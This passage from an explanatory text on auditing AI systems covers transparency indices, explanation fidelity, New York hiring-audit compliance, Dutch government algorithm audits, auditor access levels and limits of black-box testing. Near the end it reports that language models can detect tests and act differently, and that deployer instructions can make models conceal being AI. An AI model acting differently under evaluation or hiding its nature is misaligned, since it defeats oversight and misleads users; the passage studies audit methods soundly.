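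Many model cards are incomplete. *AdaQE-CG* (2026) presents a completeness index and finds that popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, tend to have fuller cards. An auditor of a less popular model will probably have less to work with. Language models can now fill in the missing fields, but not reliably. In a test on 48 cards, *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* found invented information about the primary intended users in 15. An auditor needs that field to judge whether a deployment suits the model.

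Teixeira and colleagues add that reporting has no standard form, and that these documents do not cover everything in the EU AI Act or adapt to the sector in which an organisation uses the system.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known disclosure score covers the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other firms build products. In its newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. They chose the indicators based on recent research, changes in the industry and their experience with earlier editions, and outside experts reviewed the list. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release. One is whether the company discloses how it pays the workers who produce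 its training data, where they live and what protections they have.

A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then correct its entry or disclose more, which raised scores by 9.7 points on average.

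| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | New |
| xAI | 14 | New |

The paper gives scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only the figures above match its average of 40.69. The scores apply to the companies' main models as of May 2025, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which are now old.

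Companies disclosed most about the rules for using their models and least about the data behind them. All 13 published which uses they permit and prohibit. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. Auditors need this information because training on the test questions inflates a model's score. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, although many of the 13 publish a model card or technical report.

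Like the totals that some audit tools produce, the total score can hide large differences. OpenAI and DeepSeek are only three points apart, but DeepSeek satisfied 44% of the indicators on computing power and OpenAI satisfied none. On monitoring after release, OpenAI satisfied 71% and DeepSeek none. A buyer worried about misuse and a researcher studying energy consumption would rank the two companies in opposite orders.

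### Did companies become less open?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method each time, so the rise and fall may not mean that companies became more open and then less so. In 2023 they used only information that was already public. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the companies revealed something new on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. The researchers also made some stricter. A developer could previously earn a point with a broad description of its model's capabilities, but now has to list those it specifically trained the model to have.

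The companies in the index also changed. The five that left had averaged more than 60 in 2024, while the four newcomers averaged 21.5. The published figures imply that the average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of 5 or 6 points, compared with 17 for the overall average.

Some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write a report, down from 74% the year before. One company replied that its staff were too busy.

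A score that doesn't depend on companies' cooperation would be easier to compare over time. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) proposes one in which several language models search public documents and grade how complete they are. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent only for the search, covering the six companies that sent no report. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so people still had to check the results.

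### What a disclosure score leaves out

In October 2023 EleutherAI, an open-source AI research group, published a critique of the index's first edition. The critics had worked on the model BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions involved in it, and they thought the index had scored it too low. They mainly objected that the index measures "how well-documented a commercial product is", so a company could earn points by hiring people to write documents, whatever its practices were. GPT-4 got half the points for methods and basic facts about the model, although the critics thought OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it was built. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which lets outsiders examine them directly, was worth 3 points out of 100.

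The 2025 edition partly addresses this objection. To get a point for a reproducible evaluation, a company must now release the code and prompts. But a company can also earn some points by stating that it lacks a figure, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that has it. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers. That makes them easier to compare, but it may also mean that IBM has learned to write answers that score well.

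A point doesn't show that a statement is true, either. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can tell from a model's answers whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether data workers received the pay the developer reported. An auditor would need records to check this.

Even accurate disclosures may not give readers the information they need. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to disclose whether their training data includes personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on her blog needs something else, such as a tool that lets her check whether a given page was in the training data. Shen and colleagues call this mismatch between a policy's goal and the disclosures it requires a "specification gap". They also find it unclear what effect each of the index's data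 indicators is supposed to have. Two of the researchers, Klyman and Bommasani, worked on the index themselves.

Defenders of disclosure reply that nobody can check a claim until someone has made it. Shen and colleagues call disclosure "the necessary first step" in protecting personal information, and EleutherAI agrees that transparency is crucial to independent oversight. For example, if a vendor publishes an error rate of 8%, a buyer can test the product and complain if the rate turns out to be 20%.

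This reply works only for statements specific enough to be proved wrong. In the 2025 index, 12 of the 13 companies published evaluations of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that others need to repeat them. An auditor who uses a disclosure score could count checkable statements separately.

### Testing an explanation

Disclosure describes a system in general, while an explanation gives one person the reasons for a particular decision. Developers often produce explanations after a decision, by analysing a model that is too complicated to read directly. Teixeira and colleagues warn that these explanations often fail to address users' concerns or match their level of understanding, and may not reveal bias. An auditor should therefore test whether an explanation names the factors the model actually used (whether it is faithful) and whether it is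 useful to the reader.

To test fidelity, the auditor changes the factor named in the explanation and runs the model again. Suppose a bank's model refuses 200 applicants and the explanation in each case is too much debt. The auditor lowers the debt in each application to the level of a typical successful applicant, changing nothing else. If the model now approves 150 of them, debt clearly mattered. If it approves only ten, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important. The auditor should also change a factor that the explanation doesn't mention, because some borderline applicants would succeed after almost any improvement. The altered applications have to be realistic, since a model may behave oddly when an application lists no debt but large monthly repayments.

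Some explanations are simple rules that imitate the model. Their fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules and the model agree. Suppose the model approves 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the rules match it on 890 of the approvals and 50 of the 100 refusals. Fidelity is 94% overall but only 50% for the refusals, which are the decisions that most need explaining.

To test whether explanations are useful, the auditor gives them to a group of people along with a task, such as predicting the model's decisions on new applicants or picking the change that would get a refused applicant approved. A second group does the same task without explanations, and the difference between the groups' results indicates how much the explanations help. Asking people which explanation they prefer is quicker, but they may prefer one that doesn't help them.

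A list of 300 numerical weights can describe a model exactly but be useless to an applicant. An explanation that is easy to understand but wrong is more harmful. Suppose the bank's model relies on postcodes, but the explanation attributes refusals to low income. Because incomes vary by postcode, readers who believe the explanation may predict most of the model's decisions correctly, so it passes the usefulness test. But an applicant who gets a pay rise and applies again from the same address will get another refusal, and nobody will learn that the bank is judging people by where they live, which can be a proxy for race. The auditor can expose this by changing income and postcode separately to see which one affects the decision.

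A chatbot's account of its own reasoning needs the same check, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and it can be fluent but wrong.

### Searching for audits in New York

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested notice and publication from a job seeker's point of view. In October and November 2023, a few months after Local Law 144 took effect, 155 Cornell University students looked for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. The students had an hour of training and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. Most of the employers on the original list had hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

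| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

The notices and audit reports were hard to find. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit report, often without success. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be audit reports were, although the researchers had told them to record anything plausible. One employer published its audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that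 the law didn't apply to its tool. None of the reports had enough explanation to help a job seeker decide whether to apply.

Wright and colleagues say that nobody can know whether the 95% of these employers without a published report broke the law. The law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a published report may use no such tool, consider itself exempt, still be looking for an auditor or be hiding a bad result. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders can't tell whether an employer has violated the law or never had to comply. They can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

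The researchers also emailed the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. *New Research*, a summary by Consumer Reports, one of the study's partners, points out that a hiring manager may in practice pay most attention to the tool's score, and that it's not clear how anyone would find out.

Null compliance also makes the published results hard to interpret. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. (The paper says 96% were above this threshold, but the correct figure is nearly 98%.) The tools may be fair, or employers may be publishing only the good results. Employers have a reason to withhold bad results, because the city's fines are only $500 to $1,500 a day, while a low ratio could help someone win a much more expensive discrimination case. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined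 to post it. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began their search. Wright and colleagues consider this evidence consistent with selective publication, but they can't prove it.

They recommend that the law cover any tool that reduces applicants' data to a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. They also want employers to send their reports, in a standard format, to one public repository. An auditor could then check whether an employer has published its report by looking it up there instead of searching the employer's website. No law requires employers to report how biased their human recruiters are, so an applicant who sees a ratio of 0.7 for the tool can't tell whether a person would treat them better. The researchers want employers to report this too.

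## How is accountability measured?

An organisation can publish everything about an AI system and still face no consequences when the system harms someone. Kun defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum that can ask the agent about its actions, discuss the answers and impose a sanction. In an ethics audit, the agent is usually the company or public body responsible for the system. The forum might be a regulator, a parliament, the voters, or a manager who reviews the developers' work.

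Kun's historical example is the Magna Carta of 1215, which made the king of England answerable to 25 elected barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress. If he refused, the 25 could use force.

Scholars disagree about what sanctions have to cover. Kun holds that accountability requires a sanction, which can punish either a refusal to answer or the conduct itself. Lindberg, whom Kun cites, counts only sanctions for failing to answer properly. A company that answers every question about its biased hiring tool, but that nobody can penalise for the bias, could be accountable in Lindberg's sense but not in Kun's. Kun's version suits an audit better, because Kun treats sanctions as a way to get organisations to improve their systems.

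### Five checks and their indicators

An auditor can break this relation down into five checks. Each has a paper indicator, which shows that a rule exists, and a working indicator, which shows whether people followed it in a sample of cases.

| Check | Paper indicator | Working indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision has a named owner | A document lists the owners | Share of sampled decisions whose listed owner accepts the role and has the power to change the result |
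| Records allow someone to reconstruct a decision | A logging policy | Share of sampled decisions that an outsider can reconstruct, including the inputs and software version |
| People can appeal | Decision letters explain how | Share of appeals that staff decide on time |
| The organisation must answer findings | A rule sets a deadline for replies | Share of findings that it fixes by the deadline, confirmed by a new test |
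| The forum can impose sanctions | A law or contract grants the power | Share of confirmed breaches that led to a consequence |

Working indicators can mislead too. Suppose 200 residents appeal against a city's automated benefit decisions. By the end of the year, staff have decided 150 of the appeals, 135 of them within the six-week limit. The city reports that it decides 90% on time, but 40 of the 50 open appeals are already overdue. If the auditor includes these overdue appeals, the figure is 135 of 190, or 71%.

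Even a perfect score means little if hardly anyone appeals, so the auditor could recheck 200 refusals, whether or not the residents appealed. If 20 were wrong and only one of those residents had appealed, the appeal route did not help the other 19.

Many of the auditors Schiff and colleagues interviewed lacked a simple measure of success, and the share of findings fixed would give them one. But a company with ten findings could fix the nine easy ones, report 90% and keep using a biased model, so the auditor should list the serious findings separately. Sanctions are harder to interpret, because a regulator that has never fined anyone may oversee law-abiding companies or may never have investigated them. The indicator in the table therefore starts from confirmed breaches instead of counting fines.

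### Nine Dutch government algorithms

Public audit offices check the work of government and report to elected politicians, so their audits come with a forum. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) wrote a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021 because the government had none. The court's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) explains that the framework links ethical principles such as fairness and human autonomy to its questions about governance, models and data, privacy, and IT controls, instead of having separate ethics questions.

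The Court applied the framework to nine algorithms in 2022 and described the method in its full report, *Algoritmes getoetst* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022). The auditors asked each organisation for documents showing how it had limited each risk, and they interviewed staff. At least two auditors then rated each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and the organisation could respond before the rating became final.

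The auditors then judged how much risk remained. An ineffective safeguard meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it. One high risk on an important element was enough to fail the algorithm, so an organisation could not make up for missing access controls with a good privacy policy.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Passed? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Yes | |
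| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Yes | |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments | Yes | |
| Enterprise agency | Assesses the risk of applications for COVID-19 business support | No | IT controls |
| Benefits department | Helps decide applications for housing benefit | No | IT controls |
| Social insurance bank | Helps decide applications for state pensions | No | IT controls |
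| Police | Forecasts where and when crime is likely | No | No bias checks or privacy assessment |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Outsourced without clear responsibilities |
| Identity data office | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Outsourced without clear responsibilities; no privacy assessment |

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, but so were four of the six that failed. Six organisations did not know whether access to the algorithm and its data was limited to the staff who needed it. This is a problem for accountability as well as security, because if the wrong people could have changed the code and nobody kept track, an investigator may never find out who caused a wrong decision.

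The Court chose algorithms it thought risky, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all government algorithms would fail. When members of parliament asked for the true percentage, the Court said it could not estimate it because the government had no complete list of its algorithms (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer betreffende overkoepelende / overige vragen*, 2023).

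The state secretary for digitisation quickly asked the ministries to have their own information and privacy officers judge whether the six algorithms could stay in use during repairs. Their answers satisfied her. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit welcomed her intervention but called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

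That October, the justice minister defended the police in written answers published in the *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022) of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The minister pointed out that the auditors had rated 23 police safeguards as fully effective, and said that most of the others were measures the police had taken but had not recorded well enough. If so, citizens may have been safer than the result suggests. But failing to record a safeguard is still a failure of accountability, because a forum that asks about it a year later has only the organisation's word that it was in place.

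### When paperwork and practice disagree

The Court used the same framework in 2026 to examine iTrechter, police software that analyses data from sensors such as number-plate cameras. Officers define a "profile" of behaviour that may indicate a crime, and the software reports a "hit" when a vehicle fits it. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* reports that the police fully or partly controlled most of the 48 risks the auditors checked.

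Dutch law required a data protection impact assessment for iTrechter, but the police had never carried one out. In practice, however, they had to give reasons for every profile, a public prosecutor had to approve it before use, and profiles expired after a year at most. The auditors therefore judged the privacy risk to be partly under control, whereas an auditor who looked only for the assessment would have recorded a failure.

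The police, by contrast, had a procedure for justifying profiles, so they would have earned credit on an indicator that checks only paperwork. When the auditors looked at the profiles themselves, all stated a clear purpose, but about half had no explicit argument for why the personal data was necessary, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The procedure also did not cover indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking profile picks out one group more often, and the police had taken no measures against it.

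The police did not generally track what happened after a hit, although the highway team in the audit refined its own profiles from experience. Without that information, nobody can calculate how often officers follow up a hit or how often they stop an innocent driver. If a parliament asked whether iTrechter is worth the loss of privacy, the police could not give a full answer.

Requiring more documents would not necessarily help. *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, by Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, who both work for the Court, describes an organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments. A team under that pressure may produce documents that satisfy an indicator that counts paperwork but change nothing. Comparing a sample of the assessments with what each system does would be a better test.

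### Missing inventories

The Court examines individual algorithms closely but can cover only a few. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), a letter to parliament, puts the number at three a year. In 2024 the Court counted 433 AI systems that the Dutch government was using or had tested, 120 of them in regular use. At that rate, auditing those 120 would take 40 years. Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that the government had not properly assessed the risks of about half of the 433 systems and had listed only 5% in its public register.

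Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State Comptroller, audits how the state governs AI instead of testing individual algorithms. In 2025 his office reviewed the state's AI policy and four agencies responsible for ageing, prisons, motor vehicles and transport. Agencies were using AI for purposes such as monitoring prisoners' phone calls, but Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the auditors found the guidance insufficient. The state had only just hired its first chief AI officer, according to GovTech's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says*.

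The office had already audited New York City in 2023, and it followed up in 2026. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the office's recommendations. It had defined AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun to assess risks. But it still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, consistent standards across agencies and a formal process for handling the public's concerns.

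Some of the city's policies were also voluntary. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments took place only if an agency wanted one. The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they are using more AI, and the total alone is not enough to tell which.

Recommendations rated "partly carried out" are hard to count. Counting them as successes would make the city look good, while counting only finished work would give it no credit for three years of effort. For a resident with a complaint, the second count is closer to the truth, because a steering committee doesn't give them anywhere to complain.

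A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability is supposed to fill that gap. New York City law required it by June 2026, and its tasks include assessing risks and creating a process for public complaints. By late summer the city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further about the office's work. The city therefore meets an indicator that checks only whether an accountability office exists on paper, but the office's performance, such as the share of complaints it answers within a month, could not yet be measured.

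Most of the rates in the table of indicators depend on an inventory of AI systems. To calculate the share of systems with a named owner, for example, an auditor must first know how many systems there are.

### Responsibility along the supply chain

Several organisations often share responsibility for one AI system. A developer trains a model, a vendor builds a product with it, and a deployer uses the product to make decisions. Each can blame another when something goes wrong.

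The Dutch identity data office kept good records of its officials' decisions. The government says the office archives which official judged a passport photo and which version of the software gave the advice. If the official accepts a photo against that advice, the reason stays on file for 16 years. An investigator could use these records to find out who made a decision, but not why the software had advised against the photo. An outside supplier had built and managed the algorithm, and the contract contained no clear terms about it. The office could not check whether the software still worked as intended, or whether it rejected photos of some groups more often.

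The Court holds that outsourcing does not relieve a minister or agency of responsibility. The junior justice minister later accepted this for the migration directorate's algorithm and promised an impact analysis, but questioned why auditors considered a simple search tool high-risk. Accepting responsibility is of limited use if an agency has no right to inspect the product, so the contract has to grant that right before anything goes wrong. The judicial collection agency, which passed the audit, relies on another body's vehicle data for its traffic fines. It had a written agreement on the quality of the data service and regularly monitored disruptions and performance.

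An algorithm can also pass an audit while the decisions that follow from it remain unexamined. The benefits intelligence agency compares government files and alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. Its algorithm met the requirements, but the audit did not cover the municipalities, which decide about people's income. The government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the alerts, whether the alerts were correct or what resulted from them. Partly because of the Court's work, the social affairs ministry asked the agency whether it could provide more information.

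An organization that uses AI may not consider itself a deployer. New York City's Department of Buildings told the Comptroller's auditors that it had no policies for overseeing AI because it did not use any. The local paper Forum reports that the department let inspectors use AI tools to find defects in the façades of tall buildings and did not require them to disclose it. If a tool missed a loose stone, the department's records might not show that the inspector had used AI.

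In the invented benefits chatbot example from earlier, separate audits of the city, the vendor and the developer could all miss a fault. Suppose the city raises the income limit for housing benefit in January and sends the vendor the new rules on time. The vendor loads them within the period in its contract but leaves the old rules in place. The developer's model accurately quotes whichever document it retrieves, so some residents are told last year's limit.

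| The audit covers only | What the auditor finds | What the auditor misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The model quotes documents accurately | One of the documents is out of date |
| The vendor | Staff loaded the new rules on time | Residents are losing money because of the old ones |
| The city | Staff sent the new rules on time | Nobody had the job of deleting the old ones |

All three organisations pass, but residents still get wrong answers. To find the fault, the auditor has to start from a wrong answer and trace it back through the chain. With 40 wrong answers, the auditor could ask each organisation who must correct each one. If exactly one organisation accepts the task in 22 cases, the organisations blame each other in ten, and nobody knows in eight, then responsibility is clear for only 55% of the errors.

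Separate time limits for each organisation don't guarantee a prompt correction. If the city, the vendor and the developer each have ten working days to deal with an error or pass it on, all three can meet their limits while a resident waits six weeks. The auditor should therefore measure the time from the resident's complaint to the corrected answer.

An auditor can trace errors like this only if the city, the vendor and the developer all cooperate, and a large developer has little reason to open its records for one city. If the developer refuses, the auditor can still report which errors the city and vendor could not explain.

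### Can anyone score accountability?

One objection to such indicators is that accountability depends on who holds power, which they don't measure. Kun gives this view some support. The law requires car owners to have their cars inspected, and makers of network equipment submit to testing because customers won't buy a device that fails to connect. Kun thinks that neither the law nor the market is yet strong enough to enforce AI audits reliably, and that powerful organisations may refuse to answer.

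An arrangement can score well on accountability and still fail in practice. The Magna Carta would have scored well because it named a body to hold the king to account, set out a complaints procedure and included a severe sanction. But King John had the pope annul it within three months, and civil war followed. Scores could even help the powerful, since a company with a weak regulator can get full marks for naming who is responsible, keeping logs and replying promptly, without any risk of having to change its product.

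The usual defence of accountability scores is that they measure the preconditions for exercising power, such as records and named owners, even if power itself may be hard to measure. Even the strongest regulator cannot judge a decision that left no record, or question an owner whom nobody has named. Low scores are therefore good evidence that accountability is missing, but high scores show only that a forum could hold the organisation to account if it had the power and the will.

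An auditor can collect some evidence of whether others have power over an organisation, such as whether it has refused requests for information, what happened next, and whether anyone has ever made it change or stop a system against its wishes. The Dutch benefits department had to stop using an earlier risk model in July 2020 because the model did not comply with privacy law. The data protection authority also found its use of nationality discriminatory. Checking applications without the model took more staff, because it had selected the ones most likely to contain errors. As governments come to depend on such systems, switching one off becomes more expensive and threats to do so become less believable.

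Cases like this are too rare to summarize as a percentage, so an auditor can describe each one, including who wanted the system to continue, who wanted it to stop and who prevailed.

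## How can an auditor verify what the audited organisation supplies?

Most audits rely on the audited organisation to select the records, write the documents and often to set up the version of the system that the auditor tests. AstraZeneca's auditors depended on the business to pick projects for close review, and some New York hiring audits used artificial test data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino call this reliance a common challenge in AI auditing, although in their experience the organisations that seek audits today are strongly committed to compliance. Honest organisations can also supply misleading evidence by mistake, for instance by exporting an incomplete file or testing an outdated version of the system.

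A fairness figure can be calculated correctly and still mislead if the organisation chose the sample. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) advises auditors not to let the organisation choose the sample freely, to use large samples, and to keep the right to see the full dataset or request more of it. Auditors can follow this advice only if they have enough access to the organisation's data.

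### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor chooses inputs and sees the outputs, as any chatbot user does. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its internal activity and the ability to retrain it. Grey-box access, which varies in degree, lets the auditor see part of the internals. Outside-the-box access covers surrounding material such as training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results.

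Each level suits different ethical claims:

| Access | A claim it can settle | A claim it cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | On these 800 questions, the chatbot made more errors in one language | The chatbot never gives a certain harmful answer |
| White-box | A little retraining removes the model's safeguards | People agreed to the use of their data |
| Outside-the-box | Managers knew about a fault before launch | The finished model treats men and women alike |

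A black-box auditor can prove that a fault exists by finding one example, but even a million good answers don't prove that it is absent. White-box access can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. If nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes self-described conservatives from self-described liberals, the model is unlikely to treat them differently. This is strong evidence rather than proof, because the methods for reading internal activity are still imperfect.

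Outside-the-box access can reveal decisions that no test of outputs would explain. Cen and Alur (2024) recall in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that in about 2017 Facebook's ranking formula gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. Facebook's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, but the public learned of this only from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with access to the formula could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

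### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access. The same training data or procedure can produce models that behave differently, so auditors have to test the trained model to see how the system treats people. Black-box tests are also cheap to repeat, work on many kinds of system and reveal few secrets. Casper and colleagues' work suggests that such a minimum tends to become the norm. They warn that companies have lobbied to restrict outside auditors to black-box access, and that a weak audit can give the public unfounded trust in a system.

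The two papers disagree less than this suggests, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits cannot reveal a developer's intentions or practices. But their claim that the results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice is too strong. It holds only if the auditor queries the same system that the public uses and the system responds to the auditor as it would to anyone else.

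How much evidence an organisation volunteers depends partly on whether it has to prove that it complies or the auditor has to prove that it doesn't. Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, in which a presumption stands unless there is strong evidence against it. In the benefits chatbot example, a sample of 100 questions in each language was too small to show whether the gap in error rates was above or below the city's 5-point limit. The chatbot therefore passes if the auditor presumes that the city complies, and fails if the auditor presumes that it doesn't.

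If an auditor presumes that a city's system is fair unless the data show otherwise, the city has a reason to supply as little data as possible. Requiring the city to prove fairness gives it a reason to supply plenty of data, but the same requirement is hard on small organisations. An employer with 30 applicants a year could never prove statistically that it is fair, even if it is.

### Trade secrets, security and privacy

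Wider access carries risks. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy the model, and Cen and Alur say the training procedure is arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial system. Training data may include personal details that people never agreed to share with an auditor. Some laws reflect these concerns. California's privacy law, for example, does not require businesses to reveal trade secrets in their risk assessments.

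Casper and colleagues propose safeguards against leaks, drawn from other industries. Auditors could study a model's internals through an interface that doesn't let them copy the weights. They could develop their tests on a mock model and send them to the company to run on the real one. For fuller access, they could work in a secure room on the company's premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. Auditors who leaked information would face penalties under confidentiality agreements and professional rules, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk of a leak to roughly the level posed by a company's own employees.

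These measures address much of the objection about secrecy, but some of them give control back to the company. If its staff run the auditor's tests on the real model, the auditor has to trust them to report the true results. The measures also do less for privacy, because people whose medical records are in the training data may not want anyone to read them, even in a secure room. An auditor could instead search the data on the company's computers and take away only counts.

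Diakopoulos recommends matching access to the scope of the audit. Black-box access is enough to measure a gap in error rates if the auditor can choose the questions and reach the live system. The auditor needs the weights to test whether a language model's safeguards survive retraining, and records to test a claim about consent. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who has audited around 30 AI companies, says in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving them nothing. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

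### When the deployed system differs from the audited one

The public may not be using the system that the auditor examined. The company may have updated it, a cloud provider may run a compressed copy to save money, or a deployer may have added its own instructions. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether 17 text models disclose that they are AI when users ask directly, and disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%. A single instruction not to disclose lowered the rate to below 30% even for the best models tested. An auditor who tested one of these models without the deployer's instructions could report a rate that no user would experience.

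A company facing penalties could also show auditors a better system than the public gets. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who sees only an interface run by the company cannot detect this, however many questions they ask. Answers that meet the fairness limit look the same whether or not the public system would have given them. The paper cites discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. These may have been mistakes rather than deception, but either way researchers could find them only by comparing two sources.

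*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that can change its model after an audit as long as the answers in the audited cases stay the same. The paper proves that if the model can fit any pattern of decisions, no method of choosing test cases protects the auditor better than random sampling.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much could change. In the worst case, the gap between two groups' approval rates can grow by at least

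(N − B) ÷ s,

where B is the number of cases the auditor checks, s is the size of the larger group, and N is the number of cases in which a different decision would widen the gap. Suppose a lender approves half of 500 men and half of 500 women. Refusing the 250 approved women or approving the 250 refused men would widen the gap in men's favour, so N is 500. If the auditor checks 200 of these cases, the gap could still grow by 300 ÷ 500, or 60 percentage points. With 400 checks, it could grow by 20 points.

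This worst case assumes the company can make any set of decisions. In experiments with ordinary models, the possible changes were smaller. Checking the cases closest to the model's cut-off also worked better than random sampling, but to find those cases an auditor needs to know something about the model's internals or its confidence.

A test can miss a problem even if nobody changes anything. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. Suppose questions about a new disability benefit make up 1 in 1,000 of an auditor's questions to the benefits chatbot but 1 in 5 of residents' questions. A random sample of 400 test questions has a 67% chance of including none about the new benefit. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need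 about 3,000 questions.

Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurate any estimate can be. If a condition has probability ε in the test and δ in use, and it raises the error rate by L, the worst-case average error of an estimate from m random test questions is at least

δ × L × (1 − ε)^m ÷ 4.

If the chatbot gets every question about the new benefit wrong and all the others right, this comes to more than 3 percentage points. In the worst case, an auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers still can't find a rare condition reliably. Internal access helps, but it doesn't remove the need for sampling. Srivastava calculates how many samples are enough if the auditor has a probe, a tool that detects the condition from the model's internal activity. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives about 62,000 samples for an estimate within 5 points at 95% confidence.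 The auditor would also need samples from live use.

### Language models that recognise tests

A large language model may respond to signs that it is being tested, whereas a regression model that scores loan applications applies the same formula whoever submits them. In 2025, researchers at MATS and Apollo Research asked models to sort transcripts into tests and real use. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, the models did nearly as well as humans but overestimated how often they were being tested.

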